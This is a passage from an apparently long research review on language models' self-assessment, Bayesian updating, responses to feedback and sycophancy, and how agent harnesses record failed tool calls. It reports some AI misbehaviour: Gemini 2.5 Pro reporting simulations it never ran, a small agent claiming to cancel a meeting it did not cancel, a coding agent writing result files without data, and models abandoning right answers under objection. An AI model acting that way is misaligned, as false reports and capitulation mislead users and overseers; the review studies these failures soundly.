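Eleven of the 18 models guessed too low on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's guesses were 68 percentage points below its results. Yet on ten categories of a harder exam, MMLU-Pro, its guesses averaged 86%, the same as its accuracy. The model's estimate of its own ability seems to depend heavily on the test.

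### Missing feedback, wrong feedback and faulty aggregation

An estimate made from a record can be poor because feedback is missing, because it is wrong, or because the model combines it badly. To measure the first two effects, Yin and colleagues used a simple program that searched users' reactions for phrases of approval or correction. It found a clear verdict on only 5–16% of each model's answers. Counting these verdicts over all of a model's sessions gave an average CBF of 0.852. Missing feedback lowered the average more than wrong feedback did, since correcting the wrong verdicts raised it to 0.886 and adding all the missing ones raised it to 1.

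Some of the feedback was missing because the program overlooked phrases such as "that was accurate". An improved version found verdicts on roughly 18–36% of answers. Missing verdicts can also distort the record if they are not random. Qwen-Max got 79% of its questions right, but only 50% of those on which the first version found a verdict.

Another experiment tested aggregation, the step of turning individual verdicts into an estimate. The researchers gave three models plain right-or-wrong labels for 398 of their answers. They then removed half of the labels, reversed 30% of them, or did both. The table gives each model's CBF and, in brackets, the score from counting the same labels.

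| Labels | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All present and correct | 0.989 (1.000) | 0.995 (1.000) | 0.835 (1.000) |
| Half missing, the rest correct | 0.940 (0.962) | 0.927 (0.945) | 0.885 (0.913) |
| All present, 30% wrong | 0.715 (0.718) | 0.760 (0.783) | 0.886 (0.874) |
| Half missing, 30% of the rest wrong | 0.705 (0.707) | 0.658 (0.760) | 0.860 (0.867) |

With complete and correct labels, the two stronger models made almost no mistakes, so an inability to count does not explain their poor estimates in the original sessions. Qwen2.5-7B, however, made substantial errors when adding up the labels. Its score rose when some labels were wrong, presumably because the wrong labels partly offset its counting errors.

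Wrong labels hurt the stronger models far more than missing labels did. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and 30% of its labels are wrong. Its record will show a success rate of 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68%, so counting gives a CBF of about 0.73. GPT-5.5 scored 0.715, almost the same as counting its own labels would, which suggests that it treated them as correct. A reader who knew the error rate could recover the true success rate as (0.68 − 0.3) / (1 − 2 × 0.3) = 0.95.

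Sparse feedback also makes it hard to learn how subjects differ. For 14 of the 18 models, giving every subject the same overall average beat the statistical methods that estimated each subject separately. With the improved program, this was true for 11 models. An overall average can correct a model's general level of confidence, but it can't help a user decide which subjects to check.

Even an accurate record of a model's past results may not predict its later ones well. Yin and colleagues tested six small Qwen models, using each model's results on four questions per subject to predict its accuracy on the next four. Scores for each subject gave better predictions than the model's overall average for only two of the six models, though four questions are very few to learn from.

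### Confidence during debates

Models can also receive evidence about how well they are doing before they see a result. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debate policy questions in pairs. Each side made an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one it privately estimated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to about 100%.

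| Debates | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Against a copy of itself | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Against a copy, told its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished with at least 75% confidence. A single debater may have good reason to become more confident, for example if its opponent argues badly. But its opponent should then become less confident, so the average across both sides should stay at 50%.

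The order of events may have contributed to the rise. When a model rated its chances, it had read its own latest speech but not its opponent's reply. A careful debater would allow for the unread reply, but the models apparently did not. When the researchers told models to consider explicitly why the opponent might win, average confidence rose only from 67% to 70%.

People are overconfident in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, although their estimates varied much more than the models'.

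None of the models learned who had won, so the experiment shows how they responded to opposing arguments, not to results. The researchers tried using AI judges, but different judges disagreed, and the same judge could reach different verdicts on the same debate.

### Do models update as Bayes's rule requires?

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. In terms of odds,

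new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose a model assigns odds of 3 to 1 to being strong at some kind of job, where a strong model solves 80% of such jobs and a weak one solves 40%. It should estimate its chance of solving a job at 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. If it then fails a job, the odds should fall to 1 to 1, because a weak model fails three times as often as a strong one (60% versus 20%), and its estimate should fall to 60%. If it instead solves four of its first eight jobs, its estimate should be about 55%.

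By this standard, a model in the contracts experiment could follow Bayes's rule and still have an average confidence above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1's nearly constant confidence is harder to justify, because the model would have needed to start out almost certain of its ability.

Researchers have mostly tested Bayesian updating on subjects other than the model itself. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests base models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one example, the researchers tell the model that someone prefers "social observers" and measure how this changes the model's odds that the person's favourite author is Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. They compare this change with the one Bayes's rule implies, given the probability the model assigns to each author's admirers expressing that preference.

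Larger models' updates were more consistent with the rule. The correlation between the actual changes and those the rule required rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 in Qwen 2.5 14B. But the changes were too small in every model. Qwen's were about 48% of the required size, and a small Falcon 3 model's were about 30%. The researchers suspect this is partly because the statements they used as evidence were much less probable, as text, than the names they asked about.

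Reasoning makes a large difference to how well newer models update on evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models the results of experiments on invented proteins and asked how likely each of eight protein classes was. The models had all the probabilities needed to calculate the answer. With reasoning switched off, five open models gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability by the last experiment than Bayes's rule gives. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answers.

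In a harder version that required numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it matched the program.

Models may still lose track of the evidence over a long interaction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates in games followed Bayes's rule less closely as play went on. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed the rule better than their stated beliefs did. In the simulated persuasion games of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models of all sizes deviated from the rule even when instructed to follow it.

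A model may also lack a single view of itself to update. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film's rating passing different levels. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, the answers contradicted one another in more than half the cases for nearly every model and type of contradiction. When they asked them in one conversation, contradictions fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. If self-assessments behave the same way, a model could give consistent estimates within one conversation and quite different ones in the next.

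Judging its own ability is also harder for a model than the protein problem because it isn't given the probabilities. After a failed contract, it has to estimate how likely it would have been to fail if it were generally good at such tasks, and how similar the next task is to the last. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, so their models had little chance to work this out before stating a number. They suggest repeating the experiment with longer tasks, so that models could reason about their results without solving the next task in advance.

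## Do models correct their work when told it is wrong?

Models correct some of their mistakes when someone points them out, and correct more when the feedback identifies the faulty step. But models from 2025 often repeated an error after accurate feedback, and some models, including recent ones, abandon correct answers when a user objects.

### Revising without outside help

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) has a model criticise and revise its own answer. This needs no training or answer key, so it raised hopes that models could improve their own work with only some extra computing.

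Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues disputed this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. According to *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, their work showed that self-correction is unreliable without external feedback and can lead models to replace right answers with wrong ones.

Simple arithmetic shows why revision can lower a model's accuracy. Let A be the model's accuracy before revising, r the share of its wrong answers that it corrects, and s the share of its right answers that it changes to wrong ones.

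New accuracy = A × (1 − s) + (1 − A) × r

Suppose that when a model revises its answers, it corrects 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 5% of the right ones. If it starts at 50% accuracy, revising raises its accuracy to 62.5%. If it starts at 90%, revising lowers its accuracy to 88.5%, because it has nine times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to correct.

Jie Huang and colleagues also criticised experiments that used the right answer to decide when to stop revising. Revision ends as soon as the model is right, so s is zero and accuracy cannot fall. On a question with four options, a model could pick a new option each time and be right by its fourth attempt without finding any mistakes. In ordinary use, nobody has an answer key for deciding when the model should stop.

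Many gains credited to reflection depend on outside signals, such as tests, retrieved documents or explicit error flags, according to *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025), which cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), as part of its evidence. Finding the mistake seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Tyen and colleagues reported that models could not find errors in reasoning but could correct them once told where the errors were.

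*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how much a user's comments help a model improve flawed responses. A large model and a small one each revised the responses with and without the comments.

| Flawed responses | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted flaws | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
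| Natural examples | Large | 70% | 89% |
| | Small | 26% | 53% |

The large model fixed most of the flaws without help. This may not contradict the 2023 result, because every response in this experiment was flawed, so the model had no correct answers to make wrong. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a finding by Li that weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger models, whose errors were deeper.

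### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models can correct themselves before they give an answer. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of self-correction. In reactive correction, a model goes back after an explicit error, such as a contradiction or a failed check. In proactive correction, it rechecks an earlier step even though no error is visible. Reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families consistently corrected themselves proactively, while ordinary models almost never did.

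Proactive correction is valuable because many errors never produce a visible contradiction that would trigger reactive correction. However, the researchers counted only reasoning that went wrong, recovered and reached the right answer, so their counts cannot show how often doubting its own steps led a model to abandon a correct one.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested recovery more directly by planting errors in models' reasoning. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases on school mathematics and 81.9% on a harder set of problems. The R1 models openly corrected fewer than 6% of the planted errors in school mathematics, but in 55–78% of cases they reached the right final answer while leaving the error in the text. Searching their reasoning for corrections would therefore miss most of these recoveries.

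So the 2023 conclusion does not fully hold for reasoning models, at least in mathematics. But both of these studies concern errors that a model can detect by checking its working, which it cannot do when it has simply misremembered a date.

### Ten rounds of accurate feedback

If models fail to correct their work mainly because they can't find the mistake, accurate feedback should solve the problem. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under conditions far more favourable than a user could normally provide. A "solver" model answered a question. If the answer was wrong, a second model wrote feedback on the attempt and the solver tried again, for up to ten rounds. The solver could read all its earlier answers and the feedback on each.

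The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia, graduate-level science (GPQA), general exams and two kinds of long multiplication. The researchers compared three grades of feedback:

- a bare statement that the answer was wrong
- an analysis by the solver itself, after it had seen the right answer
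- an analysis by GPT-4.1 mini, which also had the right answer

For the second and third grades, the model writing the feedback was also given a worked solution where one existed. It had to explain which step was wrong or how to reach the answer, without revealing the answer. A filter masked the answer if the feedback still contained it.

Accuracy could only rise because the loop stopped at the first right answer. Jie Huang and colleagues objected to this design, but it does no harm here because Jiang and colleagues were not claiming that the solver could correct itself. They compared its final accuracy with a target, the accuracy of an ideal model that used all the feedback it received.

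No solver reached the target. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. After ten rounds with the best feedback, even the strongest models were 15–25% below the target on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no solver exceeded 20% when multiplying by the rules of base 16.

Better feedback helped the three Llama models on which it was tested. Replacing the bare statement that an answer was wrong with GPT-4.1 mini's analysis raised their final accuracy by 27–33 percentage points on AIME and 7–13 on GPQA. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA.

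When told only that its answer was wrong, Maverick finished at about 86% on GPQA. Each question has four options, so it would have reached 100% by the fourth attempt if it had never repeated a rejected one. But models often kept choosing the same one or two options, even though the prompt listed them as wrong. Having their earlier answers in the prompt may have encouraged this repetition.

### Resistance, or inability?

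To find out why errors persisted, Jiang and colleagues gave another model, o4-mini, the full record of each problem that the Claude models never solved. It classified each failure by cause: the solver did not use clear and accurate feedback ("feedback resistance"), the feedback was poor, or something else went wrong. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 96% of the time. The table gives the share of unsolved problems that it attributed to feedback resistance.

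| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general exam) | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

The label "resistance" covers any failure to carry out good advice, whether the model ignores the advice or is unable to follow it. A solver may understand which step was wrong and still be unable to do it correctly. *AhaPro* similarly distinguishes a model that cannot produce a better idea from one that produces it but does not adopt it. On AIME, inability is at least as plausible an explanation as ignoring the advice. It is a much weaker explanation on multiple-choice questions, where choosing a different option takes no skill. The AIME figures also rest on few problems, since the 2024 contest had only 30.

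Jiang and colleagues then tried to stop the two Llama 4 models from repeating their earlier answers. Making the output more random with each round barely helped, because the answers became more varied but were seldom right. They had more success when they sampled 25 answers, discarded any that the model had already tried and picked one of the rest at random. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, but still not to the target. Repetition, which a simple filter can prevent, was therefore only part of the problem.

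The researchers found no consistent link between resistance and how well known a question's subject was or how many reasoning steps the question needed. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't explain the resistance.

Versions of the paper disagree about confidence. In the earlier one, the researchers measured it as the average probability of the tokens in the first answer. On five-digit multiplication, this had no significant correlation with accuracy after feedback, and they ruled confidence out as a cause. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Jiang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion: confidence does predict resistance. They now measure it by semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning. If pₖ is the share of answers with meaning k, then

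Entropy = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Ten identical answers give an entropy of zero, which counts as high confidence. An even split between two answers gives 0.69 (using natural logarithms).

The newer result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers measured entropy on answers given after the feedback. Repeating one wrong answer itself lowers entropy, so the measure partly describes the resistance it is meant to explain. A cleaner test would be to measure semantic entropy before the first feedback and check whether it predicts later resistance.

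All five solvers date from spring 2025 or earlier. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer and stronger models may be more receptive to good feedback, since both Llama 4 models gained at least as much from it as Llama 3.3 did. The gap to the target may therefore be a different size for the models of late 2026.

### Making the same mistake again

The tasks in that experiment each had one right answer, but *Illusions of reflection*, posted in October 2025, used a task with many possible answers. Weatherhead and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check a tempting first answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs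 5.

In half of the 64 sessions, the models had to invent four questions. Each needed a tempting wrong answer, a single right answer and clear wording, and could not copy a published test question. In the other half, the models had to find existing trick questions that were not already in a published test. Three language models judged the results, and a question failed if any of them objected.

When a question failed, the model had to explain why and write itself advice. It then tried again both with the advice in its prompt and, for comparison, without it. The table averages over all these second attempts. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the share of failed questions that the models replaced with valid ones.

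| Task | Valid at first | Valid after second attempt | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent questions | 17.2% | 28.1% | 13% |
| Find existing questions | 28.9% | 60.2% | 44% |
| Both | 23.0% | 44.1% | 27% |

Accuracy nearly doubled, but a second attempt at a failed question succeeded only slightly more often than a first attempt (27% against 23%). Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains came mostly from having another try, not from understanding what had gone wrong. In support of this, trying again without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, and a written explanation of the failure added roughly one more valid question.

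Their conclusion fits the first task better than the second. When models invented questions, they fixed failures less often than they had succeeded on the first try. They did considerably better on the second try when looking for existing questions, so being told that a particular question had failed probably helped them somewhat.

Of 567 second attempts that failed, 484 (85.4%) failed in the same way as before. A few kinds of failure accounted for most of the total, so a model that failed at random would also have repeated itself often. The researchers shuffled the kinds of failure within each task and type of advice, and estimated that chance alone would produce a repeat rate of 74.7%. The models' actual rate was about 11 percentage points higher.

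In one of the repeated failures, o4-mini submitted a riddle about lily pads that double in area each day. It had written that it must not copy from the test, but wrongly concluded that the riddle was not in the test. After being told that the question had failed, it defended its choice and submitted the riddle again.

Reasoning models did not improve more than the others. Their gain was smaller in the study's statistical model, but the average gain calculated from each model's reported pass rates is about 22 points in both groups. The results are also uncertain because the judges agreed only moderately with human raters (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

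### Giving up right answers

Models often give way to bad feedback, even though they can also resist good feedback. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found both tendencies in the same models.

Researchers asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave each model advice from a fictitious second model, along with that second model's supposed accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. In half of the trials the model could see its first answer, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx".

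When advice contradicted its earlier answer, Gemma 3 12B changed that answer 85.0% of the time if it was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer and became more confident in it, despite receiving no new information. This fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models trust an answer more when it appears as their own. On trivially easy questions, however, Gemma usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had presented as its own, so it was not just copying the visible answer.

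The other tendency was to give opposing advice too much weight. Let p be the model's confidence in its first answer and a the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, Bayes's rule gives

New confidence = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If a model is 90% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 0.27 / 0.34 = 79%. With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount when the adviser disagreed. A change that large would lower the confidence in this example to about 63%. When the adviser agreed, the change was close to correct, at 1.1 times the right amount.

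By the same formula, a model should switch answers only when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. The table shows that threshold alongside the confidence level below which Gemma switched more than half the time.

| Adviser's accuracy | Correct threshold | Gemma's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking because the adviser is right only 50% of the time. With two options, that is no better than a coin toss, so the advice should not change anyone's mind.

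In a normal conversation the model can see its earlier answer, so both tendencies operate at once and partly cancel. When Gemma could see its answer and received opposing advice, its confidence was only about 9 points too high on average. But the two errors offset each other by coincidence, and they could easily fail to do so with another model or another kind of question. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight, but the researchers could not check this for o1-preview because they had no access to its token probabilities.

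Kumaran and colleagues also measured the models' confidence before they received advice, and found that the models changed their answers less often when their confidence was high. This is better evidence than the semantic entropy result that confidence causes models to resist advice, although it comes from a much simpler task.

### Why a change of answer is not a sign of learning

To tell whether a model is learning from feedback or just complying, researchers have to compare how it responds to objections when its answer is wrong and when its answer is right. A model that gave way to every objection would correct all the mistakes users pointed out, but it would also abandon every right answer they questioned.

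*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) made this comparison with one Qwen and one Llama model. When a user objected, the models replaced 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers with wrong ones, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. By the formula for revision, objecting to every answer would raise such a model's accuracy only if it started below about 25%. Some of the imbalance is unavoidable because each question has only one right answer, so changing a right answer always makes it wrong, but changing a wrong answer may just produce another wrong one.

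The imbalance shrinks as models get larger. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested eight models from two families and found that the two rates were about equal by 7 to 8 billion parameters, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Equal rates can still lower accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time, and it changes a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones and a fifth of its wrong answers to right ones, its accuracy falls to 68%.

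Evidence on frontier models comes from Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, who tested eleven of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, mostly with reasoning switched off. Like Ackerman, they allowed for changes that would have happened anyway, by replaying each conversation with and without the user's objection. For six of the models, they used arithmetic questions with known answers and calculated

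τ = (extra changes when the answer was wrong) − (extra changes when it was right)

where "extra" means beyond the rate without the objection. A positive τ means that objections mostly undo mistakes.

When the user stated the opposite answer with moderate confidence, τ was +51 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −17 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet responded to most of the polite objections by redoing the calculation. Without an objection, 15% of its replies contained written calculations, but with four of the six polite wordings, 70–91% did, and most of those replies reached the right answer. Haiku mostly gave in. When it replied to the moderately confident objection without a calculation, it changed its answer 98% of the time. A single figure for how often each model changed its answer would not have shown this difference.

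How often a model changes its answer also depends on how the user objects. On a set of moral dilemmas, GPT-5 mini's rate of change rose by 38 points when the user stated an opposing opinion but by only 5 when the user mildly questioned the answer. Haiku 4.5's rate rose by 13 points after an opposing opinion and 22 after mild questioning. Across ten of the models, susceptibility to one kind of objection was almost uncorrelated with susceptibility to the other. Opus 5's rate hardly changed under either, but these dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the result doesn't show whether it was right to keep its answers.

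Training models to be firmer can also make them less likely to correct their mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately counts how often a model gives up a right answer when the user offers no new information and how often it corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence.

A model may also change its answer without becoming less confident, even though rejecting an answer it was confident in should make it less sure of the next one. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examined cases in which models abandoned a right answer under pressure. On average, the models gave the right answer a probability of 0.90 before the switch and the wrong answer 0.92 after it.

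## How should feedback be recorded and organised so that a model uses it?

A surrounding program, often called a harness, controls what an agent's model reads. It builds the model's context, runs the commands the model writes and adds the results. When a command fails, most harnesses leave the command and its error message in the context and have the model continue. This is a basic kind of scaffolding, the structure developers put around a model to organise what it reads and does. Small changes to how a failure is recorded can change the model's next step, even when the information stays the same.

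### Why a recorded failure can lead to a repeat

In August 2026, Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether reading about a failed command makes a model less likely to write it again. The six models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and worked in a simulated office with twelve tools for jobs such as finding a contact or writing a file. Gumaan took a correct command, added a typical mistake such as a missing argument, and compared the probability the model gave to this faulty command before and after the harness recorded its failure. If C is the context before the attempt, a the faulty command and o the error message, the corrective gain is

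G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, o)

A positive gain means the record makes a repeat less likely, as intended. All six models had a negative gain, averaging −17.38. The average per token was −1.03, so each token of the faulty command became, on average, about 2.8 times as probable as before.

Gumaan also compared the faulty command with three alternatives, one correct and two wrong. The faulty command's share of the probability among these four rose from an average of 0.06 to 0.54 after the failure, when it ranged from 0.25 in Llama-3.2-1B to 0.88 in SmolLM2-135M.

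The record of a failed command puts the command's text into the context, where the model can copy it, and also shows the model that the command failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, n, which read "Call recorded."

Copying term = log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)

Meaning term = log P(a | C, a, o) − log P(a | C, a, n)

The two terms add up to −G. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the copying term was 9.91 and the meaning term 4.00, so G was −13.91. Across the six models, the copying term accounted for 83% of the total.

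If a model learned from the error message, the meaning term would be negative. In the office tasks it was slightly positive, perhaps because the message named the tool and the argument again. It was slightly negative when three of the models repaired Python functions and read real error messages. Those messages therefore made a repeat less likely, but the copying term was typically about 61 times as large as the meaning term.

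Rewriting the error message made little difference. A longer message with a hint about the right argument made no measurable difference. Quoting the faulty command again, as Python's error reports often do, made a repeat more likely. Replacing the command with a description of what went wrong removed about 76% of the effect. On the models where Gumaan tried it, a bare "[attempt 1 failed]" worked at least as well as the description, so the benefit came from leaving out the command.

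### Four remedies for repetition

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps for each, and compared four remedies:

- describing the failure in place of the failed command
- banning the failed command, by blocking the last token whenever the model was about to complete it again
- telling the model in words not to repeat a failed command
- deleting the failed attempt from the context

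| Remedy | Tasks solved | Failed commands that were repeats | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Describe the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Ban the command | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Forbid repetition in words | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Delete the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Describe and ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the attempt led to by far the most repeated mistakes. It restored the context that had produced the mistake, and because the model always chose its most probable token, it made the same mistake again. A model that sampled its tokens at random would vary more, so deleting the attempt would probably do less harm.

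The ban stopped exact repeats but did not make the model change its approach. In one task, the model used a badly formed command to try to save a converted distance to a file. Without the ban, it wrote the same command five times. With the ban, it added pieces of the error message to the faulty command as an extra argument.

None of the remedies that clearly reduced repetition helped the model solve more tasks. With a written instruction not to repeat itself, the model solved 14 tasks instead of 10, but the fall in repetition was too small to be statistically significant. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for the extra successes. Besides repeating itself, the model wrote prose where it needed a command in 18% of its actions, for example announcing that it had cancelled a meeting without cancelling it.

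### Larger models have a different problem

The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family. A line fitted to the six results shows the effect reaching zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model can move that point as low as 20 billion or as high as 79 billion. Gumaan therefore makes no prediction for large models.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, November 2026) reported the same measure for open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The average gain was +0.45 per token in the smaller models and +0.52 in the larger ones, and recording the failure made a repeat more likely in only about 12% of cases. The tasks differed from Gumaan's, so the two studies can't show at what size the effect reverses. But they suggest that most models people now use for agent work, unlike Gumaan's small models, don't usually become more likely to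 repeat a failure when it is recorded.

Repeating a command is sometimes the right response, so a positive gain isn't always desirable. Woo and colleagues distinguish temporary errors, such as an overloaded server, where the model should try again; fixable errors, where it should change the command; and permanent errors, such as a refused permission, where it should stop and tell the user. With the standard record, five of six models repeated the command after at most 37% of temporary errors.

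The researchers then varied where the error appeared and whether it came with a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Record of the failure | Qwen3-8B retries after temporary error | Qwen3-8B stops after permanent error | Llama-3.1-8B retries after temporary error | Llama-3.1-8B stops after permanent error |
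|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| Standard, with guidance | 8% | 100% | 98% | 10% |
| Note in the user's message, attempt deleted | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Same note, with guidance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The guidance states the right action, so the rows with guidance measure whether a model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose an error. Even so, Qwen3-8B ignored 92% of the advice to retry when it came in the tool's result, but followed all of it when it came in the user's message. Without guidance, moving the error to the user's message made the model retry too readily, including after 40% of permanent errors.

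Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem and retried after almost every error. When the harness deleted the failed attempt, the model did not stop in any of 60 cases, even when told "Do not call any tool again". It stopped 98% of the time when the harness kept the failed attempt and put the note and guidance in a new user message after it. Llama-3.3-70B stopped 95% of the time with the standard record, 2% with the attempt deleted, and 100% with the attempt kept and a new message added. Deleting a failed attempt can therefore disrupt good behaviour in a large model as well as a small one.

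For models outside the Llama family, keeping or deleting the attempt made almost no difference on these artificial errors. Woo and colleagues also inserted errors into records of real coding sessions. Qwen3.6-27B chose the right action in 57.8% of cases when the attempt was kept and 45.6% when it was deleted. The difference for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was smaller and could easily be due to chance. With the attempt kept and the note added, both models chose the right action about 34 percentage points more often than with the standard record.

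On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, automatically adding such notes raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points in models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark. The harness had to infer the type of each error from its wording, and its notes gave the right guidance for only 30% of ToolMaze's errors. Supplying the exact error type raised success by another 17 to 19 points. Better information about the error therefore mattered at least as much as where the error appeared.

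The notes may also reduce false reports. In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a server that refused access. Without the notes, the agent wrote a result file in 5 of 12 runs despite having no data. With the notes, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. Advice to retry carries a risk, however, because a repeated payment or database change could go through twice.

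Woo and colleagues review studies that disagree about how much the content of an error message matters. In one, by Ray and Goyal, feedback that listed the permitted alternatives raised the number of tasks a model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50. In another, by Prokopiou and colleagues, raw database errors worked about as well as more detailed explanations. A list of permitted alternatives lets the model choose an answer, which may be why it helped more than explanation did.

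### Should the harness clear the context before a retry?

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that it always should. Yang assumes that a task has T steps, each with error rate ε₀ on the first attempt and a higher rate ε₁ on every later one, because the failed attempt has contaminated the context. The chances of completing a first and a later attempt are then p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T, and the chance of success within K attempts is

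P = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

Yang applied this to a commercial coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6% within three. Yang's formula matches the actual 81.2% if p₁ is 11.3%. If each task takes eight steps, a step would then go wrong 7.1 times as often after a failure as before one.

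This figure is not good evidence of contamination. Yang calculated the one unknown, p₁, from the same result that the formula is meant to fit, so the match is automatic. The ratio also depends on the assumed number of steps, and would be 3.7 with one step per task. Most importantly, the tasks an agent fails at first are harder than average, so later attempts would succeed less often even in a clean context. For example, in Yang's own data, another coding agent, USEagent, started afresh on every attempt and solved 33.2% of tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. That shortfall is twice as large as the one Yang attributes to contamination.

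The advice to clear the context follows from the assumption that a failed attempt can only do harm. Gumaan's small model and the two Llama models are counterexamples.

Controlled experiments show that a model's earlier mistakes can cause later ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model looked up the number for a given word and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, and even with an error-free history it was lower than at the start. Larger models were also affected, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected.

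Copying may explain part of this effect on multiple-choice questions. *Pigeonholing* (2026), a study of seven open models, reports that accuracy fell by 10–42% after one earlier mistake in the context and by 24–62% after five. More than three-quarters of the wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the context.

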